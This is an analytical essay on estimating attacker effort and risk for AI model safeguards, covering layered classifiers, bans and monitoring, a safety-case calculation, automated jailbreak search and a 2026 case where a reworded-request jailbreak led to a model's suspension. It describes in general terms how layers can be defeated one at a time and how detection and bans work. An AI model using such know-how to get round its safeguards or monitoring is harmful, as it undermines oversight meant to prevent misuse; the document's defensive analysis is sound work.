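A profit-seeking thief would choose burglary, although an analyst who looked only at cost would protect the network. The thief must also turn the code into a product, which costs another $1 million and carries its own risks, so the whole scheme makes an average profit of $319,000. For $2 million, the company could halve the burglar's chance of getting in, and the thief would then lose $896,000 on average. A $1 million package that doubled the burglar's expected penalty for the break-in would still leave the thief an average profit of $219,000.

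The earlier method picks the most profitable option at each OR node separately, so it can miss the best overall plan. Jürgenson and Willemson calculate the attacker's exact average profit and prove that it is never lower than the earlier method's figure. The time their calculation takes grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

Profit is a reasonable guide to fraud and extortion, but Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that terrorism doesn't fit their model well. A person who wants to kill many people may go ahead even if he expects to lose money and go to prison. For that kind of misuse, a developer should look at what an attacker can achieve with the resources he has.

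*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) calculates the most damage an attacker can do on a given budget. In its example, a cyberattack on a factory costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage, while breaking in and bombing the production robot costs 5 units and does $310,000. An attacker with 4 units can't afford the bombing but can still do $210,000 of damage by launching the cyberattack and forcing a door. Unlike a tree with a single goal, this approach also counts harm from attacks that miss their main goal.

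### When layers multiply the effort

Adding up the steps of a route assumes that the attacker can complete each one separately. Layered safeguards may not allow this. Suppose, in a made-up example, that two layers each let through 1 in 100 candidate jailbreaks, independently of each other.

If two layers each take about 100 tries to pass, an attacker who can see which one stopped him needs about 200 tries in total, provided he can keep what passed the first layer while changing the rest to pass the second. An attacker who sees only a refusal can't tell when an attempt has passed one layer, so he must find one that passes both at once, which takes about 100 × 100, or 10,000 tries. With three layers, the totals would be about 300 and 1,000,000.

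The difference also affects how useful bans are. If the developer bans an account after three blocked requests, 200 tries use up about 66 accounts, while 10,000 use up more than 3,300.

Multiplying the layers' pass rates is justified only if the layers have different weaknesses, as the barriers in a chemical plant do. If 1 in 100 candidates passes the first layer and half of those also pass the second, then 1 in 200 passes both. The attacker needs only about 200 tries, even if he never learns which layer stopped him.

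Double encryption is the classic case of layers that seem to multiply the work but only add to it. Encrypting a message twice with different 56-bit DES keys appears to force an attacker to try 2^112 pairs of keys. But suppose he has one message in both its original and its encrypted form. He can encrypt the original with every possible first key and store the results. Then he decrypts the encrypted version with every possible second key and looks for a match. This takes

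2^56 + 2^56 = 2^57 operations,

so the second encryption adds 1 bit of security instead of 56. The attacker also needs a huge amount of storage and a second known message to rule out accidental matches, so the attack is harder in practice than 57 bits suggests. It works because he can test the two keys separately and compare the results in the middle.

Research on layered AI safeguards has found that attackers can sometimes defeat the layers one at a time, with much less work than defeating them all at once. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks a request, though people with harmless requests then learn less about what went wrong. Attackers may still find other ways to tell which layer blocked them. Estimating the total effort by adding the effort for each layer is therefore safer than multiplying, unless testers with ordinary accounts have attacked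 the complete system and needed much longer than that sum.

### Switching to another model

The developer cannot control the 3-hour route in the invented tree, because it goes through another company's model. FAR.AI's tests suggest that such routes exist, since two of the four leading models were far easier to break than the other two. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the models' combined security depends greatly on the weakest ones an attacker can reach.

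Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more lasting problem because the developer can't fix downloaded copies. According to the published summary of Davies' talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but he didn't give that figure in the talk. The security company F5 cites a measurement by the research institute Epoch AI in which the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. In July, the developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which F5 says narrowed the gap further.

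One conclusion is that a single developer's safeguards are pointless. If the attacker can get the same help elsewhere in 3 hours, it makes no difference to him whether this developer's model takes 23 hours to break or 230. The safeguards would then mainly inconvenience honest users and send attackers to a company that may watch them less closely.

The opposing view is based on the effort and risk of switching models. FAR.AI expects a refused attacker to try several models, but he may give up, settle for something less harmful or attract enough attention to get caught. The extra work is probably small, though. Suppose two of four models take 3 hours to break, the other two take longer, and the attacker doesn't know which are which. If he spends up to 3 hours on each in random order, he needs 5 hours on average instead of 3. A public ranking of safeguards would save him those 2 extra hours.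 The risk of getting caught may deter him more, if the developers of the well-protected models investigate failed attempts.

A better reason to keep strong safeguards is that the weaker model may not be able to do the task. The minimum is then 23 hours, and the developer can raise it. But if an open-weight model catches up after four months, the minimum drops to 3 hours, however good the closed model's safeguards are. Four months is an average for general capability, and the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. The delay also gives others time to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws that the new model can find.

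The minimum also hides what developers can achieve together. If two closed models each take 3 hours to break, the minimum stays at 3 hours until both improve. Each developer could use the other's weakness as an excuse to do nothing. This is a good argument for a common standard, although a standard wouldn't let developers recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Safeguards on one model do little against a determined attacker if an open-weight model gives equally good help, but they can matter a great deal for abilities that only well-protected models have. A developer can find out which case applies by asking testers to attempt the same harmful task with the strongest open-weight model. If the testers succeed, the developer should publish how long they took alongside the time for its own model.

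## Turning attacker effort into an estimate of risk

A developer can't estimate the expected harm from attacker effort alone, even with a correct figure for the easiest route. A safe that takes more than 30 minutes to break into protects its contents if an alarm goes off at the start and guards arrive within 20 minutes, but a burglar nobody notices can keep working until he gets in. The expected harm also depends on how many people try and how long each of them will keep going.

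### Delay, detection and response

Engineers who protect nuclear sites calculate the chance that guards reach an intruder in time. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a version of this calculation that ran on a programmable pocket calculator. Sandia National Laboratories' training course *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) works through the case of a saboteur who wants to destroy a pump. Each step he takes has a chance of setting off an alarm, and the example assumes that any alarm goes off as he completes the step.

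| Step | Time it takes | Chance of detection | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 seconds | 10% | 308 seconds |
| Get through the outer door | 84 seconds | 60% | 224 seconds |
| Get through the wall | 120 seconds | 70% | 104 seconds |
| Get through the inner door | 84 seconds | 90% | 20 seconds |
| Destroy the pump | 20 seconds | 100% | 0 seconds |

The guards need 120 seconds to arrive. An alarm at the outer door leaves them enough time, but an alarm at the wall comes 16 seconds too late. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm is still useful. The chance of interrupting the saboteur is the chance that at least one alarm goes off by then:

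1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6) = 64%.

Adding a fence that took ten minutes to get through would leave the chance of interruption at 64%, because the extra delay would come before any alarm. Sandia National Laboratories calls delay without earlier detection "not meaningful", except perhaps as a deterrent. But adding 30 seconds of delay at the pump would give the guards 134 seconds after an alarm at the wall. That would be enough time to respond, so the wall alarm would count too, and the chance of interruption would rise to 89%.

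The course also combines three improvements: a response time of 40 seconds, the extra 30 seconds at the pump and a 90% chance of detection at the outer door. Together they raise the chance to 99.73%. Without the better door sensor it would still be 98.9%, so the site may not need all three.

The guards must also overcome the intruder when they arrive. If they manage this 80% of the time (an invented figure), they stop 0.64 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the attacks on this path. The site's rating is the result for its weakest path.

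Somebody also has to recognise the alarm as genuine. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a raid on a storage building that takes 155 seconds, while the guards need 140 seconds to respond. A sensor on the building's door almost certainly detects the raiders, but there is no camera to confirm the alarm and only 100 seconds of the raid remain, so the module rates the protection very low. With cameras, a second door and restraints on the containers, the raid takes 240 seconds, including 160 after the doors, and the rating rises to very high.

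### Bans and monitoring as a response

For an AI model, the alarm is a blocked or suspicious request, and the response may be a ban, a fix for the jailbreak or a report to the police. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests, then warns the user and finally bans the account. Staff review the most serious cases and can report the user to the authorities.

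The calculation for guarded sites carries over with days instead of seconds. Suppose an attacker already has a working jailbreak and needs the model's help for 20 days. On each day there is a 10% chance that the monitoring catches him and a reviewer agrees, and the developer then takes five days to cut him off. These numbers are invented. Only alarms in the first 15 days come in time, so the chance of stopping him is

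1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79%.

If the developer reacted within one day, the chance of stopping the attacker would rise to 86%. For an attacker who needs only five days of help, a five-day response never comes in time, while a one-day response would stop him 34% of the time. Fast reactions therefore matter most against short projects, though neither response helps if he can get all his answers in one afternoon.

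An attacker's search for a jailbreak gives the developer more chances to react, because failed attempts produce blocked requests. But time spent practicing on another company's model gives the developer no such chances, because it doesn't trigger an alert.

A ban is also a weaker response than an armed guard, because the banned person can open another account and keep the answers he already has. Unless the police find him, the ban mainly takes up his time, so the developer can count that time as part of his effort.

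### From red-team time to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the model with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths per year.

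The first input comes from a red team that tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester produces an evasion-cost curve, which relates the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests answered. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

Clymer and colleagues test bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and give more erratic results. In the main test, the developer tells a tester when a real user would have lost the account, and adds time to the tester's total. A second red team measures how much time to add, by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Since testers may not break the law, experts adjust the result for illegal methods such as using stolen documents. For example, if a tester needs ten days to find a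 jailbreak and would have lost six accounts, and each new account takes five days to get, the evasion cost is

10 + (6 × 5) = 40 days.

The second input is how much time attackers are willing to spend, which the developer estimates by surveying experts on the threat. Clymer and colleagues call this "willingness to pay", although they measure it in time. The same experts estimate the number of attempts a year, the damage from each success, and an attacker's chance of success without the model after a given amount of time. They use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate an attacker's chance of success with an unguarded model.

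For each situation, the expected harm is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after *t* days, and *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers will spend *t* days. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attackers. The uplift is the harm the model adds:

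uplift = *R* with the guarded model − *R* without the model.

Safeguards enter through the success curve. Someone who wants answers to *r* requests and can make use of *Q* answers a day needs *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. Getting past the safeguards takes him another *E*(*r*) days, so

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose an attacker wants 60 answers and can use three a day, which takes 20 days. If the safeguards add 40 days, he needs 60 days to reach the chance of success he would have had after 20 without them. Clymer and colleagues treat *E*(*r*) as a random quantity because some attackers get past the safeguards faster than others.

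### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt a certain attack. The safeguards add 40 days of work for each of them, no matter how many answers they want. This would be the case if nearly all the work went into finding a universal jailbreak.

| Time an attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance without the model | Chance with an unguarded model | Chance with a guarded model |
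|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 10% | 3% | 10% | 8% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.045** | **0.16** | **0.095** |

With the unguarded model, for example, the expected number is

10 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.16,

or about one success every six years. Without the model there would be one every 22 years, and with the guarded model one every 10 or 11. The unguarded model adds 0.115 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.05, so the safeguards remove about 57% of the added risk.

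All of the remaining uplift comes from the most patient attackers. Someone who will spend 60 days has only 20 left after getting past the safeguards, too few for the model to help, while someone who will spend 180 days still has 140 left. If the most patient group made up 20% of attackers instead of 10%, and the least patient group made up 50%, the uplift would double to 0.10. A developer therefore needs to know much more about the few very persistent attackers than about the many who soon give up.

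If somebody publishes a free, working jailbreak, evading the safeguards takes almost no effort and the expected number of successes returns to 0.16. The uplift more than doubles, from 0.05 to 0.115, although the model and its attackers haven't changed. Successes won't rise to that level immediately, because attackers still have to do the rest of the work.

The published equations also have a gap that affects the 60-day group. Applied literally, they give these attackers the same chance as someone with 20 days and an unguarded model, which is zero, even though the group had a 0.5% chance without any model. Since an attacker can always stop using the model, the table uses the higher of the two chances. Using zero would lower the expected number with the guarded model to 0.08 and the uplift to 0.035, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. The higher figure may slightly overstate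 the risk, since some attackers will waste weeks on the safeguards before they give up.

The paper's second equation, which gives the risk without the model, also appears to contain a misprint. In the version of 23 May 2025, it uses the success curve for the unguarded model, but Clymer and colleagues clearly mean the separate curve they define for attackers without the model. With the printed curve, the example's uplift would be 0.095 − 0.16 = −0.065, which would mean that releasing the guarded model prevents attacks.

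It is also hard to define "without the model". If attackers can get equally good help from an open-weight model, the baseline is already 0.16, the same as in the unguarded column, and even an unguarded release adds no risk. If the other model gives only some of that help, the baseline is between 0.16 and the chance of success with no AI help. The developer has to update the baseline whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

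### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk.

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks of work | Quick harms |
| A fixed number of people try each year, spread evenly over time | Patient attackers who wait for a good moment, or news that prompts more people to try |
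| Attempts are independent | Attackers who share jailbreaks or learn from each other |
| The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | A model that also increases the damage or encourages more people to try |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, and only spend more time on evasion | Attackers who ask only what the safeguards let through |
| Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | Quick harms, for which a script may use hundreds of answers a day |

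The calculation works least well for harms that can be carried out quickly. An attack on a computer network that takes three days with a jailbroken model, for example, falls below the two-week minimum, so the calculation leaves it out. Lowering the minimum would include it, but the experts would then need a new estimate of how many people try, probably a much higher one, since far more people will spend three days on a project than 180. Safeguards that take 40 days to bypass would still deter most of them. But once one person had published a jailbreak, the rest could finish in three days, before the developer had time to react. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave very fast harms as an open question.

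Patient attackers create a different problem, because the calculation counts the days people work rather than the days that pass. Someone who waits six months for another person to publish a jailbreak spends no time working on the safeguards. If everyone in the 60-day group did this and the 180-day group did not, the expected number of successes in the example would rise from 0.095 to 0.14. A developer could account for this by estimating how often jailbreaks become public and how long they keep working.

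The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the attempts are independent. Independence does affect whether successes come together. An expected 0.095 successes a year could mean one success every 10 or 11 years or ten together every 105 years, and a society may find the second much harder to cope with. Sharing between attackers changes the expected number when it lowers the evasion cost, as the free jailbreak does.

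A developer can make the estimate more conservative by letting testers choose the easiest requests first, since a real attacker needs answers to particular questions. It can also assume the highest plausible number of useful answers a day. But these cautious choices add up, and Clymer and colleagues warn that a very conservative evaluation may end up "crying wolf" and burden developers without good reason. They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

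### The case against attack probabilities

The number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage are the same three factors that American officials have used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists. The usual formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods based on this formula can guide spending badly.

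Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, went further and argued that such probabilities don't work for deliberate attacks in general, because a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may read the risk assessment and act on it. If he avoids the targets that the defender ranks as most likely, because he expects them to be well guarded, the ranking becomes wrong. If he is unsure what will work and picks the attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would turn out to be right.

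The problem remains even if the defender keeps the assessment secret, because the attacker can do research of his own. In one of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so the formula tells the defender to concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Protecting only B then saves an average of

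0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while protecting both saves

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives.

The defender's estimate of 60% was reasonable given what he knew, but he wrongly assumed that the attacker would act on the same knowledge.

Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox give these hypothetical figures for two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
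|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A defender who has only the totals would strengthen the protection against A. But B is the easier attack for both groups, and A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. If the defender's spending pushes attackers from A to B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. An AI developer could make the same mistake with its own logs. If experts mostly attack the biology safeguards while amateurs attack the hacking safeguards, the biology safeguards may look weaker even if they are stronger.

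A critic replied that intelligence analysts already take the terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. They also quoted an evaluation of a government system for predicting political crises. Simple models that relied mainly on past events came close to the target of 80% accuracy but missed every new outbreak of conflict.

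Brown and Cox suggest that defenders list the probabilities that fit what they know, then choose the action with the least bad worst case across that list. They also suggest focusing less on guessing where attacks are likely and more on making infrastructure withstand them. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes another alternative from Cox's earlier paper. In this approach, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. An attack tree can help with that prediction.

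### Why a release decision still needs a frequency

These objections are strongest when a defender divides a budget among targets, because attackers can switch to the targets the defender neglects. A developer that spends everything on biology safeguards because its experts consider hacking unlikely would be overlooking this. The calculation by Clymer and colleagues avoids part of the problem, since it includes attackers who differ in persistence and who respond to safeguards by spending more time. But it doesn't account for attackers who switch to another kind of attack or another company's model.

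To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to judge whether the total risk is acceptable, and an effort figure alone can't settle that. Safeguards that take an attacker 40 days to break may be ample if ten people a year attempt an attack and far too weak if 10,000 do. A developer that releases a model without estimating the number of attackers is still making an assumption about it.

The developer can at least state that assumption openly. Suppose it will accept at most 0.06 added successes a year. In the worked example, each attempt adds 0.005 successes on average with the guarded model, so the limit allows

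0.06 ÷ 0.005 = 12 attempts a year.

The experts then only need to judge whether the true number of attempts is above or below 12, which is easier than estimating the exact number. If a free jailbreak is circulating, each attempt adds 0.0115 expected successes, and the limit falls to about five attempts.

The experts may not be able to answer even this simpler question. If they can only estimate that there are between 5 and 30 attempts a year and that the most patient group makes up between 5% and 20% of attackers, the uplift could be anywhere from 0.0125 to 0.30. Brown and Cox's approach would suggest judging only by the worst case, which means the developer should hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards. That rule is sensible when a single success could kill many thousands of people, but for smaller harms it could block almost any useful product, because somebody can nearly always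 imagine a worse case.

ORNL warns that a calculated result for a guarded site can suggest more accuracy than the data support, and the same is true here. A developer should publish the range of results, the inputs that produced it, and the conclusions that don't depend on the number of attempts. In the example, the safeguards remove 57% of the added risk whether 5 people try or 500, as long as the mix of attackers stays the same.

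Some measures reduce risk without making the safeguards harder to defeat. The AI Security Institute mentions strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as an alternative to relying on a model's safeguards. In the calculation, this lowers the chance of success or the damage per success. Halving the damage per success would halve the expected harm in all three columns of the example. Stronger infrastructure would also protect against attackers who use another company's model or no model at all.

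## Keeping a rating current after release

The expected-harm calculation uses an effort figure that testers measured on a particular date, usually before release. After release, the effort attackers need tends to fall, even if the developer doesn't change the safeguards.

One cause is the number of people who try. Clymer and colleagues point out that release opens a system to a far larger group than any red team. Most of these people mean no harm, but they may find and share a universal jailbreak that someone else then misuses. Suppose that finding one takes 5,000 hours of work on average, at a constant rate, and that a red team spends 1,000 hours looking before release (all the numbers are invented). The team has an 18% chance of finding it. If 2,000 curious users then spend an hour each on the problem every week, the chance that one of them finds it within four weeks is

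1 − exp(−8,000/5,000) ≈ 80%.

The average wait is two and a half weeks. The safeguard is still as hard to break as it was at release, but users have done the work of breaking it in their spare time.

The system also changes. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced how often Claude Fable 5 handed biology questions to a less capable model by about 85%. The update was meant to help people with harmless questions, such as how to read a lab result. It may have made no difference to attackers if the classifier only got better at recognising harmless questions, but a test run in July, before the update, can't show that. New features, such as file uploads or tools that the model can operate, raise the same doubt because they give attackers new ways to submit a request.

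### When software does the searching

AI can also take over the attacker's work. The AI Security Institute's expert needed about seven hours to break the stronger of the two models Davies compared, which is $1,050 of labour at an assumed $150 an hour. The table compares the expert's search with a hypothetical program that finds the same jailbreak by sending many more requests, at $0.05 each.

| | Expert | Program |
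|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 7 hours | None |
| Requests | 200 | 5,000 |
| Cost of labour | $1,050 | $0 |
| Cost of requests | $10 | $250 |
| Total cost | $1,060 | $250 |

The safeguard's rating has dropped from seven to zero in expert hours, although an attacker still has to spend $250. It has dropped by about three quarters in dollars and risen 25-fold in requests. Elapsed time is also a poor measure, because it depends on how many copies of the program run at once. One copy making a request every three seconds takes about four hours, while ten copies take 25 minutes.

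The loss of the skill barrier may matter more than the lower price, because anyone with a copy of the program can run it.

Recent work suggests this change has begun. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Franco (2026) ran an automated campaign against two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests, and had a panel of three AI models check every apparent success. He concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

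Neither result shows how much effort a novice would need. Franco counted successes on individual requests, which is an easier goal than a universal jailbreak, and AISI's researchers are specialists who had to invent their technique first. The experts who used automated tools to break one of Anthropic's later classifier systems also needed substantial effort, but once such a tool is public, other attackers can use it without repeating that work.

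Developers should keep measuring how long experts take to get past the safeguards, because the results allow comparison with earlier models. They should also add an automated test and report how many dollars, requests and accounts it uses, because a program that sends thousands of requests may lose far more accounts to bans than an expert who thinks before each one.

### What repair can restore

When a jailbreak becomes known, a developer can block it to raise the effort attackers need again. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks from its own classifiers, the internet and a bounty, adds them to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours.

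The benefit depends on how fast the repair comes. If a new jailbreak becomes public some time after each repair, the share of time during which a working one is available is

repair time ÷ (time until the next jailbreak + repair time).

The table continues the invented example, in which 2,000 people each spend an hour a week searching.

| Average effort to find a jailbreak | Time until the next one | Repair time | Share of time with a public jailbreak |
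|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours | 17.5 days | 14 days | 44% |
| 10,000 hours | 35 days | 14 days | 29% |
| 5,000 hours | 17.5 days | 7 days | 29% |
| 5,000 hours | 17.5 days | 1 day | 5% |

Halving the repair time achieves as much as doubling the effort an attacker needs. It is probably easier, because a developer can hire more people to work on repairs.

The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the developer learns of each jailbreak immediately, but a small group may keep one to itself for months. It also assumes that every repair forces attackers to start over. The GPT-5.6 tests cast doubt on this, because AISI found new jailbreaks after each round of repairs.

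Testers can measure the effect of repairs directly if the developer keeps making them during the test. In the safety case, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours and whenever a tester gets three requests answered. Clymer and colleagues consider this fair because, in their example, a novice can't use more than three answers a day. If an attacker's script used hundreds of answers a day, this update schedule would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Apart from these repairs, the developer does not train its safeguards on the red team's requests, because the safeguards might then learn to stop these testers but not other attackers.

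### Expiry dates, retests and deadlines

A claim about attacker effort should have an expiry date, because some of the decline in the effort required is gradual. Suppose the developer requires an attack to cost at least $500, a test puts the cost at $1,050, and better software halves it every four months (the requirement and the rate are invented). The cost falls below the requirement after 4.3 months, so the claim should expire after four months. Cheaper computing also gradually reduced the cost of breaking DES encryption, but over decades.

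The expiry date is only the latest date for a new test. Some events should bring it forward.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer loosens or rebuilds a classifier | The timed test in every domain the classifier covers |
| The developer releases a new version of the model | The timed test, and the check on how good the jailbroken answers are |
| The developer adds a way to submit or process requests | The timed test, using the new feature |
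| Somebody publishes a new attack method or program | The expert and automated tests, with the new method available |
| A working jailbreak appears online or for sale | The test of how fast a novice can reuse it, followed by repair |
| A rival releases a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards | The risk calculation, since attackers may switch |

Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing because a developer that tests only occasionally has to guess what happens between tests. Their red team keeps working after release, for months if necessary. It searches the internet for jailbreaks, as a real attacker would, and can buy them on a novice's budget. A bounty with the same rules could serve the same purpose.

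The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. The price itself is useful because it shows who can afford the jailbreak. If it falls from $40,000 to $4,000 (both invented), a novice with less than $30,000 can now afford it. Buying a copy lets the developer repair the weakness, though the jailbreak remains on the market.

Finally, the developer needs a deadline for reducing the risk. In the safety case, the developer must do this within one month of learning that the risk is heading for its limit, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough for their example. Simulated novices begin their projects at random times, and a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless at a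 chosen moment. Because the projects take months, the risk crosses the limit only three months after the jailbreak appears.

A developer that needs one month to react can therefore miss the jailbreak for two months and still act before the risk reaches the limit. This holds only under the simulation's assumptions, including that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse. If news of a free jailbreak attracts more attackers, the risk will reach the limit sooner.

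A month is far too long for harms that take only days. The only response fast enough may be to cut off access first and repair the safeguards afterwards. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release, which seems especially worthwhile for a step that would interrupt service to every customer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes how a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, a leading model, three days after its release. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners who defend computer systems. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's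 hacking tests.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's own staff, the American and British governments and private organisations had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected someone would eventually find one. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks take a great deal of effort, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to catch whatever got through. It kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks after the fact.

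Thousands of hours of testing is little compared with the time that hundreds of millions of users can spend on a model. If testers worked for 3,000 hours (an assumed figure) without finding a universal jailbreak, and success comes at a constant rate, the tests show with 95% confidence only that finding one takes more than about 1,000 hours on average. A thousand users trying to find one could put in that much work in an hour.

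The report that led to the model's withdrawal concerned a much smaller problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the new models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called officials. The next day officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone that evening.

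#### Effort and severity

Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic asked to review Amazon's findings, describes them in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for the flaws but responded to a differently worded one. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the technique easy. The public accounts use words like "easy" and "simple" but don't measure the effort in hours or dollars.

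The jailbreak therefore took little effort, but it seems not to have helped an attacker much. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could write such code too, including its small Haiku 4.5. The severity scale Anthropic later proposed would give such a jailbreak a low score for capability gain. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that the jailbreak added little, though Moussouris also judged the behaviour to be ordinary defensive work.

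Anthropic attributes the gap between an easy jailbreak and thousands of hours of failed attempts to what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker can get past the classifiers without getting anything dangerous. This explanation is plausible, but it means a single effort figure can't describe the system. Getting into the margin took little effort. No tester had yet obtained broad help with hacking, although AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before release.

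#### Whether the decision used the effort

The government has not published any measure of attacker effort to justify the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. The letter that partly restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), refers to "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches the wrong people.

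Officials also gave other reasons. One told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. This suggests that the government cared more about what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed than about how hard the safeguards were to defeat. That is defensible for a very dangerous model, since an easy bypass in the first days may mean that more serious ones will follow. But by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique did not unlock the abilities that set Mythos apart.

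Their other complaint was about repair. Fortune reports that White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. If both sides had agreed beforehand how quickly Anthropic must repair a jailbreak of a given severity, they would at least have had a standard for judging its response.

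Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. This is hard to dispute, since AISI had broken every system it tested. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, arguing, according to CyberScoop, that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". Members of Congress questioned the procedure. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo called the order a significant new use of export control powers, and Kessler confirmed that no other departments had reviewed it.

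#### The return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had written that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, because the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

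Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, weak original safeguards can hardly have been the only reason for the order.

DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company opened a HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks, began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. It will start to deploy countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it gave no deadline for the rest.

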